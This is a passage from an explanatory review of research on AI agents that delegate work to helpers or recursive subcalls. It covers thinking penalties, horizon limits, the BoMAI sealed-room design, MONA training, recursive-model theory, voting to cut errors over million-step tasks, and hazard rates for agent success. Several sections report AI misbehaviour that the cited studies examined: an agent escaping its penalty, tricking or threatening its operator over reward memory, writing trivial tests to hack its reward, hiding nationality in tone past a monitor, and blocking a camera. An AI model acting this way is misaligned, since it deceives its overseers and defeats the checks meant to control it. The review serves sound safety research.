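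The ticket machine also shows roughly how far this protection extends. Suppose one plan in 1,000 lets the agent escape the penalty permanently. Escaping raises its net result on every later task from 0.8 to nearly 1, a gain of about 0.2 per task. With 100 tasks to come, the total gain is about 20, so a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping is worth 0.02, which equals the penalty for considering another plan. With more tasks than that, an agent that knew these figures would keep searching until it found the escape. The protection is therefore strongest for an agent that has few tasks ahead or doesn't suspect that an escape exists.

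Kinniment observes that an agent with even a small, constant chance of finding the loophole at each step will almost certainly escape eventually. A 1% chance per step comes to about 63% over 100 steps, as it did for the satisficer that picks among acceptable plans at random. Keeping the total to 1% over 100 steps would require a chance of about one in 10,000 per step. Once it escapes, the agent no longer has a reason to be mild, so it maximises fully from the next step on. A partial escape could lead to the same change more gradually, because an agent penalised less for thinking searches harder and is more likely to find a way to escape completely. Kinniment warns that this could make the switch sudden and hard to predict.

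A penalty on thinking might also lead an agent to turn itself off when further computation is no longer worth the penalty, but this is useful only if the agent hasn't already delegated to helpers.

### Moving and fixed horizons

A limit on how far ahead an agent looks seems harder to get around by delegating, because an agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for a helper whose benefits come next year. Much depends on whether the limit moves as time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares two kinds of agent. One has a fixed lifetime and cares about every reward up to, say, step 100 and about nothing later. The other always cares about the next $H$ steps, so its horizon moves forward as time passes.

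In an example with $H = 2$, the agent cares about the present step and the next one. At each step it can either take a prize or wait. The prize is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, and the agent can take only one. At step 1 it decides to wait and take the 2/3. At step 2 it can see the 3/4, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing.

An agent with a moving window can give step 3 no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment exactly when the relative weights of future steps stay the same as time passes. A moving window doesn't meet this condition, but a fixed lifetime does, and so does *geometric discounting*, in which each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before.

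An agent that foresees this disagreement with its later self may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself in advance, as Lattimore and Hutter note. If the agent at step 1 expects its later self to keep waiting, its best unaided option is to take the 1/2 at once. A program that would take the 2/3 at step 2, whatever the agent wanted by then, is therefore worth up to 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 to it. So a short horizon can give an agent a reason to leave behind something that its later self doesn't control. The program has to act only at step 2, and the agent that writes it doesn't care what it does from step 3 onwards.

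It isn't clear how often this happens. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have a moving horizon, and Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in them, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

An agent that values only the current episode has a fixed horizon, so it has no such conflict with its later self. It gains nothing from work a helper does after the episode ends, so it has no motive to build a lasting helper, but it also has no motive to stop one. Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests pass within the hour, and at minute ten it starts a background program that keeps editing files. If the program is still running at minute sixty, stopping it would earn the agent nothing, and could reduce its reward by using a step that could have gone into passing another test.

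### A sealed room

One response is to make sure that a helper can't affect the agent's reward before the episode ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called *boxed myopic AI*, or BoMAI. It is a *reinforcement learning* agent, meaning it learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

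The agent can't affect anything outside the room until the door opens, and by then the operator has given all the rewards that count toward the agent's objective. A helper outside the room would therefore act too late to be useful. The appendix describes a possible room, with a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, near-vacuum between the layers, and explosives that destroy the whole set-up if the pressure rises.

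Cohen and colleagues point out a flaw in this argument. The agent has to learn how its world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, not the number the operator entered. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room, one that would eventually alter the memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well. The design therefore favours models of the world that need little memory during an episode, because a model that also tracks events outside the room should need more.

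Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough preference of this kind, the agent will very probably settle in the end on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses the actions in some of the early episodes. The results depend on two assumptions:

- The true world is among the models the agent considers, and the mentor's true way of acting is among the policies it considers. To guarantee this, the agent might have to consider every computable possibility, so nobody could actually run it.
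- Any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a true one. The evidence offered is a comparison of programs for ten simulated tasks, in which the larger tasks tended to have wider neural networks. Cohen and colleagues present it mainly as a sign that the assumption is testable.

The safety theorem also applies only in the long run, once the agent has settled on a harmless model. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the period before that.

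The proof depends on both the room and the short horizon. An agent with internet access can start a program that affects its reward within the same episode, so the proof no longer applies. The agent's indifference to what happens after the episode can still cause a problem inside the room. It might threaten the operator with damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have "no incentive to disable the threat" afterwards. Cohen and colleagues don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

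### Foresight through approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that shortens the horizon to a single step and doesn't need a sealed room. It is a defence against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

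$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that judgement without seeing what the action leads to. With ordinary training, an agent can learn to do something at step 1 that makes cheating possible at step 2, because step 1 gets part of the credit for the later reward. MONA gives it no such credit. In effect the agent's later self is a helper, and MONA removes the reward for setting things up for it.

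Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, followed by bad code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, across ten training runs of each kind. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it.

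In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant, where the correct answer was to accept, it described the finances favourably, and for an otherwise identical English applicant it described them with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score barely moved, and it was about as high as an agent could get without using nationality.

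The third environment was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this, so an agent that blocked the camera with one block could score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the one-step agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some settings it still succeeded without cheating.

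Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment with a series of auctions. They expected ordinarily trained agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA agents to bid against each other. The ordinary agents tried several forms of collusion, but they too settled on competitive bidding, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from MONA.

The short horizon applies only to training. The overseer's long-term aims can still shape the agent's behaviour through the approval reward $r^A$. This is deliberate, because a purely short-sighted agent would often be useless. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, the one-step agent acts exactly like an agent that optimises over the whole future. The overseer therefore affects how far ahead a MONA agent's behaviour reaches, and the agent's safety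 depends on where the overseer's judgement comes from.

In a further loan experiment, the researchers passed the rewritten application to a frozen model and used its decision as the approval, instead of judging the application directly. The hidden signals returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality, even though that model was a separate decision-maker that training never changed. A prediction market could fail similarly, according to Farquhar and colleagues. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and bases the approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

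Even with a careful overseer, MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may stumble on the first half of a long hack because that half looks good by itself, or it may have aims that didn't come from its reinforcement learning. It will also tend to miss good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, in which they expected people could detect and correct most reward hacking.

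MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, which is its most serious gap for an agent that can start helpers. Launching a subagent or a program can be one step, even if the helper then runs for days. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. An overseer approving a program before it runs would need to predict from the code what the whole run will do.

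## What short calls can compute when they can call one another

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a language model that can read only a limited amount of text at once but can call itself. They prove that it can carry out computations exponentially longer than that limit if the calls can nest deeply enough. If the nesting stops at a fixed depth, it can solve no more than a model that works alone and summarises its notes as it goes.

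### Calling and returning

Their *recursive model* has two operations. The model *calls* by writing a question between two special markers. The scaffold then pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the question. The model *returns* by writing an answer between two other markers. The scaffold then deletes the context that produced the answer and adds the answer to the end of the context that made the call. A new context can make calls too, so the contexts form a *stack*, and the model reads only the top one.

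A puzzle from the paper's appendix shows how this works. Some scientists are deciding whether to join a project, and the model has to find out whether any set of decisions meets all the conditions. Four of the conditions concern only Alice and Carol:

1. Alice joins or Carol stays out.
2. Alice stays out or Carol joins.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice stays out or Carol stays out.

The model tries out one decision at a time.

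| Contexts in the stack, oldest first | What the model does in the newest one |
| :- | :- |
| Puzzle | Calls, to try "Alice joins" |
| Puzzle → Alice joins | Calls, to try "Carol joins" as well |
| Puzzle → Alice joins → Alice and Carol join | Finds that condition 4 fails and returns "No" |
| Puzzle → Alice joins | Calls, to try "Carol stays out" |
| Puzzle → Alice joins → Alice joins, Carol stays out | Finds that condition 2 fails and returns "No" |
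| Puzzle → Alice joins | Has no options left and returns "No" |
| Puzzle | Calls, to try "Alice stays out" |
| Puzzle → Alice stays out | Finds that condition 3 requires Carol and condition 1 excludes her, and returns "No" |
| Puzzle | Has no options left and answers "No" |

For puzzles like this one, the researchers changed the basic rules in two ways. Every context includes the original puzzle, and the parent keeps each question beside its answer, so that an answer such as "No" doesn't appear without its question.

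*Local space* is the length of the longest single context, and *global space* is the length of the whole stack. For a stack $\mathbf{S}$ of contexts $s$,

$$\mathrm{LS}(\mathbf{S}) = \max_{s \in \mathbf{S}} |s|, \qquad \mathrm{GS}(\mathbf{S}) = \sum_{s \in \mathbf{S}} |s|.$$

If the three contexts in the third row held 300, 350 and 400 tokens, the local space would be 400 and the global space 1,050. The model's context window limits only the local space, because the scaffold can keep paused contexts in ordinary storage.

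### Three levels of computing power

Let $n$ be the length of the problem. A quantity grows *polynomially* if it is at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$, and *exponentially* if it grows like $2^n$. When $n$ is 50, $n^2$ is 2,500 and $2^n$ is about a quadrillion.

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how many steps and how much tape a *Turing machine* needs to solve them. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. $\mathsf{TIME}(T)$ is the class of problems it can solve in $T$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(S)$ is the class it can solve with $S$ squares of tape. A machine with little tape can still run for a very long time, because it can reuse the squares. Fifty squares that each hold a 0 or a 1 have $2^{50}$ possible contents, and the machine might go through all of them.

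Now let $\mathsf{RM}(S, D)$ be the class of problems that a recursive model can solve with no context longer than $S$ and at most $D$ contexts in the stack. When $S$ is at least $n$, the results are

$$\mathsf{TIME}(O(S)) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S), 1) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(\tilde{O}(S^2)),$$

$$\mathsf{SPACE}(S) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S), O(1)),$$

$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S)}) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S), \infty).$$

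Here $\subseteq$ means "is contained in", $O(S)$ means at most a constant multiple of $S$, and the tilde hides some smaller factors. If the context may grow polynomially with the problem, the three lines give three familiar classes:

| Arrangement | Contexts in the stack | What it can solve |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One sequence that nobody shortens | 1 | Problems that take polynomial time (P) |
| One sequence with summaries, or recursion to a fixed depth | 1, or a fixed number | Problems that take polynomial space (PSPACE) |
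| Recursion without a depth limit | Any number | Problems that take exponential time (EXPTIME) |

Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, and they widely believe that it is also larger than PSPACE.

The unassisted sequence is weakest because each reasoning step permanently takes up space in its context, so a context of $S$ tokens allows at most about $S$ steps.

Two contexts are enough to reach the second level. The lower context only opens new ones, and the upper one carries out the computation. When the upper context is nearly full, the model summarizes the computation so far and returns the summary as a new question, which the lower context passes to a fresh context. Scaffolds use essentially the same method when they compact a conversation or pass notes from one coding session to the next. The method is efficient because the total number of tokens is only a constant multiple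 of the number of steps.

Deep recursion reaches the third level because no context ever stores the whole tape. To find the machine's state at step 1,000,000, a context calls others to find its state at step 999,999 and the symbol it was then reading. Those contexts make similar calls about step 999,998, and so on back to the start, where the answers come from the input. Each context needs room only for the input, a few short answers and the numbers of one step and one tape square. Twenty binary digits can number a million steps, and each further digit doubles the length of the computation the model can follow.

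The stack may need about as many paused contexts as the computation has steps, which here is about a million. The contexts also keep no record of earlier answers, so they compute the same ones repeatedly. The proof's bound on the number of contexts opened is proportional to $4^T$ for a computation of $T$ steps, and $4^{20}$ is about a trillion. When $T$ is exponential in $S$, the bound is doubly exponential in $S$. Saving each answer for reuse would reduce the total to a single exponential, but the basic recursive model has nowhere to save it.

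Recursion also doesn't remove the need to read the input. The theorems assume that the whole input fits in a single context, and Yang and colleagues note that recursion doesn't help find a fact in a long document until the relevant passage is in the context.

Finally, the theorems show only that a suitable model exists. For each problem, some small, fixed transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) makes every call and return correctly, assuming an idealised form of attention and exact arithmetic. Training might never produce it. A trained model makes mistakes, and a wrong answer from one context can spoil every context below it in the stack. Discarding the working helps a little, because a false start that doesn't affect the answer disappears with its context.

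### Richer scaffolds and caps on depth

Besides opening and closing contexts, real scaffolds run tools, choose among models and check results. Yang and colleagues represent such a system as a set of fixed control programs that can query models and tools and start one another. If each running program stores at most $L$ symbols, the whole system can solve only problems solvable in time exponential in $L$, and plain recursion can already solve those.

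The proof relies on the small number of different questions that can be passed between programs. With two symbols and $L = 10$, there are only 2,047 possible questions, counting the empty one. An ordinary computer can list them all in a table and fill in the answers, starting with the questions that require no further calls and using their answers to work out others. The table has at most $2^{O(L)}$ entries, and it is finished when a pass through it adds no new answers. If the call depth is fixed, the computer can instead keep the whole stack in memory, which takes only a constant multiple of $L$.

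This argument assumes that the models and tools are not much more powerful than the system around them, and that each always gives the same answer to the same question. A shared file doesn't fit the second assumption, because one context can change what a later one reads. With a file of unlimited length, a model with a short context could act as a Turing machine, reading and changing one symbol at a time, and so run a computation of any length without recursion.

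In theory, if only questions and answers pass between contexts, a cap on call depth limits the system to problems that a single agent with summaries could solve, and no improvement to the scaffold can remove that limit. Without the cap, the longest possible computation grows exponentially with context length, even if the operator keeps every context short.

A depth cap is a weak restriction in practice. An agent with summaries can run for exponentially many steps, so the cap doesn't limit how long the system runs or how much it spends. It does limit the size of a tree in which each agent may start only a fixed number of others. The theorems describe how requirements grow with problem size, but they don't identify the depth at which a cap would begin to prevent a given task. With a context window of a million tokens, two contexts could run for longer than anyone could pay for.

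### Two experiments with trained recursion

Yang and colleagues also trained models to recurse. Their first experiment used logic puzzles like the one about Alice and Carol, from the 2,100 in *SATBench* (2025) by Wei, Wu and colleagues. Each puzzle is a *SAT* problem written in words. Solving it means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, so guessing scores 50%. Easy puzzles have 4 to 19 conditions, medium ones 20 to 30 and hard ones 31 to 50.

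The researchers ran a standard search algorithm on easy and medium puzzles and wrote out its steps as calls and returns. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on these records and tested it on 100 new puzzles at each level.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Recursive model, fine-tuned | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
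| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 96.5% | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 97.6% | 92.6% | 78.0% |

The last two rows come from Wei and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues left those models out of their comparison. Both models did better than the recursive model on hard puzzles, although they too are now old. The recursive model's 64% is still interesting because the model is tiny and its training included no hard puzzles, but with 100 puzzles the margin of error is about nine points either way. A larger problem is that only the recursive model was trained on easier puzzles of this kind. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same searches in an ordinary format, so it can't separate the benefit of recursion from that of learning a good algorithm.

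The second experiment does make that comparison. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 Go board can force a win. To prove a win, it is enough to find one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, whereas proving a loss means checking every move. An exact solver wrote out the proofs, and the researchers trained the same small network, with 3.18 million parameters, on three versions of them:

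- a single *chain of thought*, in which the whole proof stays in view
- PENCIL, an earlier method that also works in one context but erases each finished part of the proof and keeps its result
- the recursive format, in which each position has its own context and returns only "Win" or "Lose"

| Format | Longest context needed | Proofs correct, usual lengths | Proofs correct, longer searches |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
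| Chain of thought | 16,356 tokens | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| PENCIL | 595 tokens | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursive | 54 tokens | 91.8% | 38.5% |

The first two columns of figures are for test positions like those in training. For the last column, the researchers trained on the shortest proofs and tested on the longest. Written as a chain of thought, the training proofs averaged 677 tokens and the test proofs 6,956.

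A proof counted as correct only if the network predicted every token correctly, given the correct text up to that point. In the recursive format, the longer proofs averaged 9,876 tokens across 316 contexts. The network got 38.5% of them entirely right, which corresponds to roughly one error per 10,000 tokens if errors are independent.

Getting the right verdict is easier than producing a valid proof. At the usual lengths, the networks working alone gave the correct verdict for 96.9% of positions with a chain of thought, 96.5% with PENCIL and 99.2% with recursion. They gave both a correct verdict and a valid proof for 81.6%, 90.6% and 96.9%. Some correct verdicts came from faulty reasoning, most often in the chain-of-thought format. Yang and colleagues didn't measure verdicts on the longer searches, so the advantage shown there is in reproducing the solver's proof.

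### Problems longer than those in training

A network given its whole chain of thought has all the information the recursive one has, and more, so its collapse on longer searches needs an explanation. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) proposed that the extra text lets a network learn the wrong rule.

The researchers tested this on arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To add the squares of 2 and 3, for example, the recursive network opens one context that returns 4 and another that returns 9, then adds them to get 13 and keeps the 3. They trained two networks with the same six-layer design on the same problems, one on the full record of each computation and the other on one context at a time.

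When the test problems resembled the training problems, hiding the rest of the record made little difference. The recursive network needed fewer examples at first, but the chain-of-thought network caught up. A proof in the paper helps explain this: with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant multiple of the parameters, a chain-of-thought network can work out which part of the record the recursive one would see.

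The gap appeared when the researchers trained only on records of up to 595 tokens and tested on longer ones:

| Length of the test record | Recursive | Chain of thought |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0.5 to 1 times the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The two networks would have scored the same on a test limited to the lengths used in training, although one of them could handle much longer computations. Testing a system of short calls only on short tasks may therefore give a misleading picture of how long a task it can handle.

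To find out what the chain-of-thought network had learned, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a hidden part of the computation produces a digit $z$, and the problem is to add a second number to the last digit of $z^4$. During training, they chose the second number so that the answer was always $z$ itself. If $z$ is 3, then $z^4$ is 81, its last digit is 1, and the second number is 2. A network that sees the full record can copy the 3. In the test, the second number no longer made the answer equal $z$. If it is 5, the right answer is 6, but a network that copies will still answer 3.

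The chain-of-thought network got 7.0% of these test problems right and gave the copied digit on 92.7%. The recursive network, whose top-level context never contains $z$, got 87.3% right. Across six such shortcuts, the recursive network scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, and the chain-of-thought network scored between 0.3% and 14.7%.

In theory, a recursive network that has learned the correct response to a particular context is guaranteed to give the same response whatever larger problem surrounds it. The guarantee doesn't cover contexts the network has never seen, which accounts for part of the fall to 76.4% on the longest records. Some of those records needed single contexts longer than any in training. When Yang and colleagues left these records out, the score rose to 85.0%. The shortcuts were artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often large language models rely on similar ones.

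### Models that choose their own subtasks

In all these experiments, a solver or a fixed set of definitions had already determined how to split each problem. A general-purpose language model has to decide for itself what to delegate, and without training it can choose badly.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, let two such models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, call themselves from a programming environment that held a long text. On questions that required combining information from the whole text, DeepSeek's score fell from 42.1% to 33.7% and Kimi's from 60.0% to 55.0% when subcalls could make their own subcalls. Each condition had 20 questions and was run once, so those drops amount to only one or two questions. Running time changed much more. To find one item in a text, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds without recursion, 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two. In one case,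 DeepSeek was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

Training can change this. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models when to delegate and what to ask for. Each agent in the tree receives a reward for completing its own task and, in some of the experiments, a bonus based on the proportion of its helpers that complete theirs. One test was a crafting game in which making an item may require making its ingredients first. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on items four to six levels deep, with recursion capped at depth 6, then raised the cap to 12 and gave it items seven to nine levels deep. The model generalised to these harder tasks by delegating, in some cases through ten levels.

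The crafting game is a favourable case because a program can check whether a helper has made the right ingredient. Most subtasks that an agent invents have no known correct answer to check against. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, note that most work on training agents to delegate still covers only one level of delegation. In their method, the parent writes a list of weighted success criteria before the helper starts, so that the parent can't fit them to the result. A separate training signal rewards criteria that rank verified successes above failures. This raised average scores by 5.38 and 13.14 points on two sets of text-based tasks, compared with earlier recursive agents. The method reduces the need for outside checking, but a program or another model still has to verify the outcomes used to train the criteria.

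## Experiments on splitting long tasks into short steps

The theorems about recursion assume that every call answers correctly, but real calls make mistakes. If a task has $s$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability $p^s$. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

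A scaffold can reduce these errors by making three calls for each step and taking the answer that at least two of them give. Even if all wrong answers agree with each other, the majority is wrong only when two or three of the calls are, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

The probability that all 1,000 steps succeed is now about $0.9997^{1000} \approx 0.74$, though this takes three times as many calls. Voting on three complete attempts would barely help, because almost no complete attempt is correct.

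The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The calls make their mistakes independently. If a step misleads the model once, it may well mislead it again.
- Software can tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for a move in a game and hard for a paragraph of a report.
- Somebody knows how to divide the task into steps that a call usually gets right. If a call gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, extra votes make the error more certain.

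### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models that tried to write out a whole solution in one go usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

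In the experiment, the model made one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passed that position to the next call.

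For each move, the scaffold kept calling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability $p$ and all wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each call is correct 99% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead at each step gives a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99% and takes about one more call per step. The method can handle tasks this long because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

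The scaffold also discarded suspect answers and called the model again. It rejected any answer longer than 750 tokens, any in the wrong format, and any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one very long answer, the model treated a disk as free to move although another lay on top of it, then repeated the same reasoning until it reached its output limit. Discarding suspect answers hardly changed the average error rate. Its main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

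Meyerson and colleagues chose a model by testing several on a sample of moves and estimating what the full run would cost with each. Of OpenAI's commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest expected total cost, thousands of dollars below the other two. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable. The researchers therefore used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required an answer to lead by three votes.

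The system got every move right. It made more than three million calls because each move needed at least three, but very few needed many more. One move took 18 votes, the most of any. In the wrong answers among the published samples from that move, the model treated the bottom disk on one peg as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers placed disk 13 at two different positions in the list, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates.

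The researchers supplied the division into moves, the strategy and the format of the positions. Models often suggest the same strategy when asked, but they didn't have to find it in this run. The researchers could also measure error rates in advance because they knew the right answers. A short program can print the whole solution, but they wanted to test reliable execution, not puzzle-solving. Each call produced only the next move, and the scaffold repeated this in a loop for a million moves.

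Splitting the task also made the voting affordable. If each call makes $m$ moves and a vote counts only when the whole block matches, the expected cost rises by a factor of about $1/p^{m-1}$ compared with one move per call, where $p$ is the chance that a single move is correct. At 99% accuracy per move, blocks of 100 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and blocks of 1,000 by about 23,000.

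### Steps that fail every time

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting because its moves are all about equally easy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red pieces and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding and jumping. With $n$ pieces on each side, the puzzle takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. Using one call per move, with voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts at $n=11$ (143 moves), 16% at $n=12$ (168 moves) and none at $n=13$.

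The failures came from a few moves on which the model was wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but left one piece out of a long row of the same colour when it wrote out the new position. More votes can't correct these errors. A method that completed a task of a million moves can therefore fail on one of fewer than 200, because the worst step matters more than the number of steps. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might help, as the disks in the Towers of Hanoi are numbered. If so, whether splitting a task works depends partly on how the problem is written down.

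The paper's own remedy gives the model slightly more context. When the answers for a move disagree, the scaffold prompts the model to continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before, and takes votes from these longer sequences. The success rate of o4-mini at $n=13$ rose from zero to 76%. This took about four to six times as many tokens as plain voting, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 on the largest puzzle. The hard steps also differed between models, so a mixture of models might get past some of them.

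### Error rates during a long run

The formula $p^s$ also assumes that a model is as accurate at step 1,000 as at step 1. Under that assumption, the longest task that a model completes with probability $q$ has about

$$\frac{\ln q}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% chance of success, this comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the formula to show that an improvement too small to notice on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

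They then tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant from step to step. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. Each message named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, made a mistake within 15 messages in more than half of its runs.

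Accuracy per step fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers to control what share of them were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at the hundredth message than at the first, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger models were no less affected by these errors.

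Splitting a task can therefore help even without voting, because a call with a fresh context doesn't contain the earlier mistakes. The benefit depends on the model. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not affected by mistakes in the history. In a single call, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of the addition task and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. On the larger checkers puzzles, GPT-5.2 without voting did better when it could choose how many moves to make per call than when it had to stop after each one.

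### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks seldom come in equal steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of its results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, which means that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. If it succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person $h$ minutes, its chance of success on a task of $t$ minutes is

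$$2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 19-minute tasks. Whatever the half-life, tasks with an 80% success rate would be about a third as long. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a wider gap, with models reaching 80% success only on tasks a sixth to a quarter as long as those they completed half the time.

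In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaced the constant hazard rate with a Weibull curve, $e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, which fit better. Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls over time when $k$ is lower. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The curve implies that agents do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard would predict, and worse on short ones.

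Anyone who wants to chain short steps together needs to know the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a length one-twentieth of that given by METR's curve, although the two fit the data about equally well.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success rate against task length can't establish that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 1% per minute on half of all tasks and 10% per minute on the rest. Across very short tasks, the average hazard is 5.5% per minute. Among hour-long tasks, almost all the successes are on the easier half, so the curve declines by only about 1% per minute. The hazard therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.

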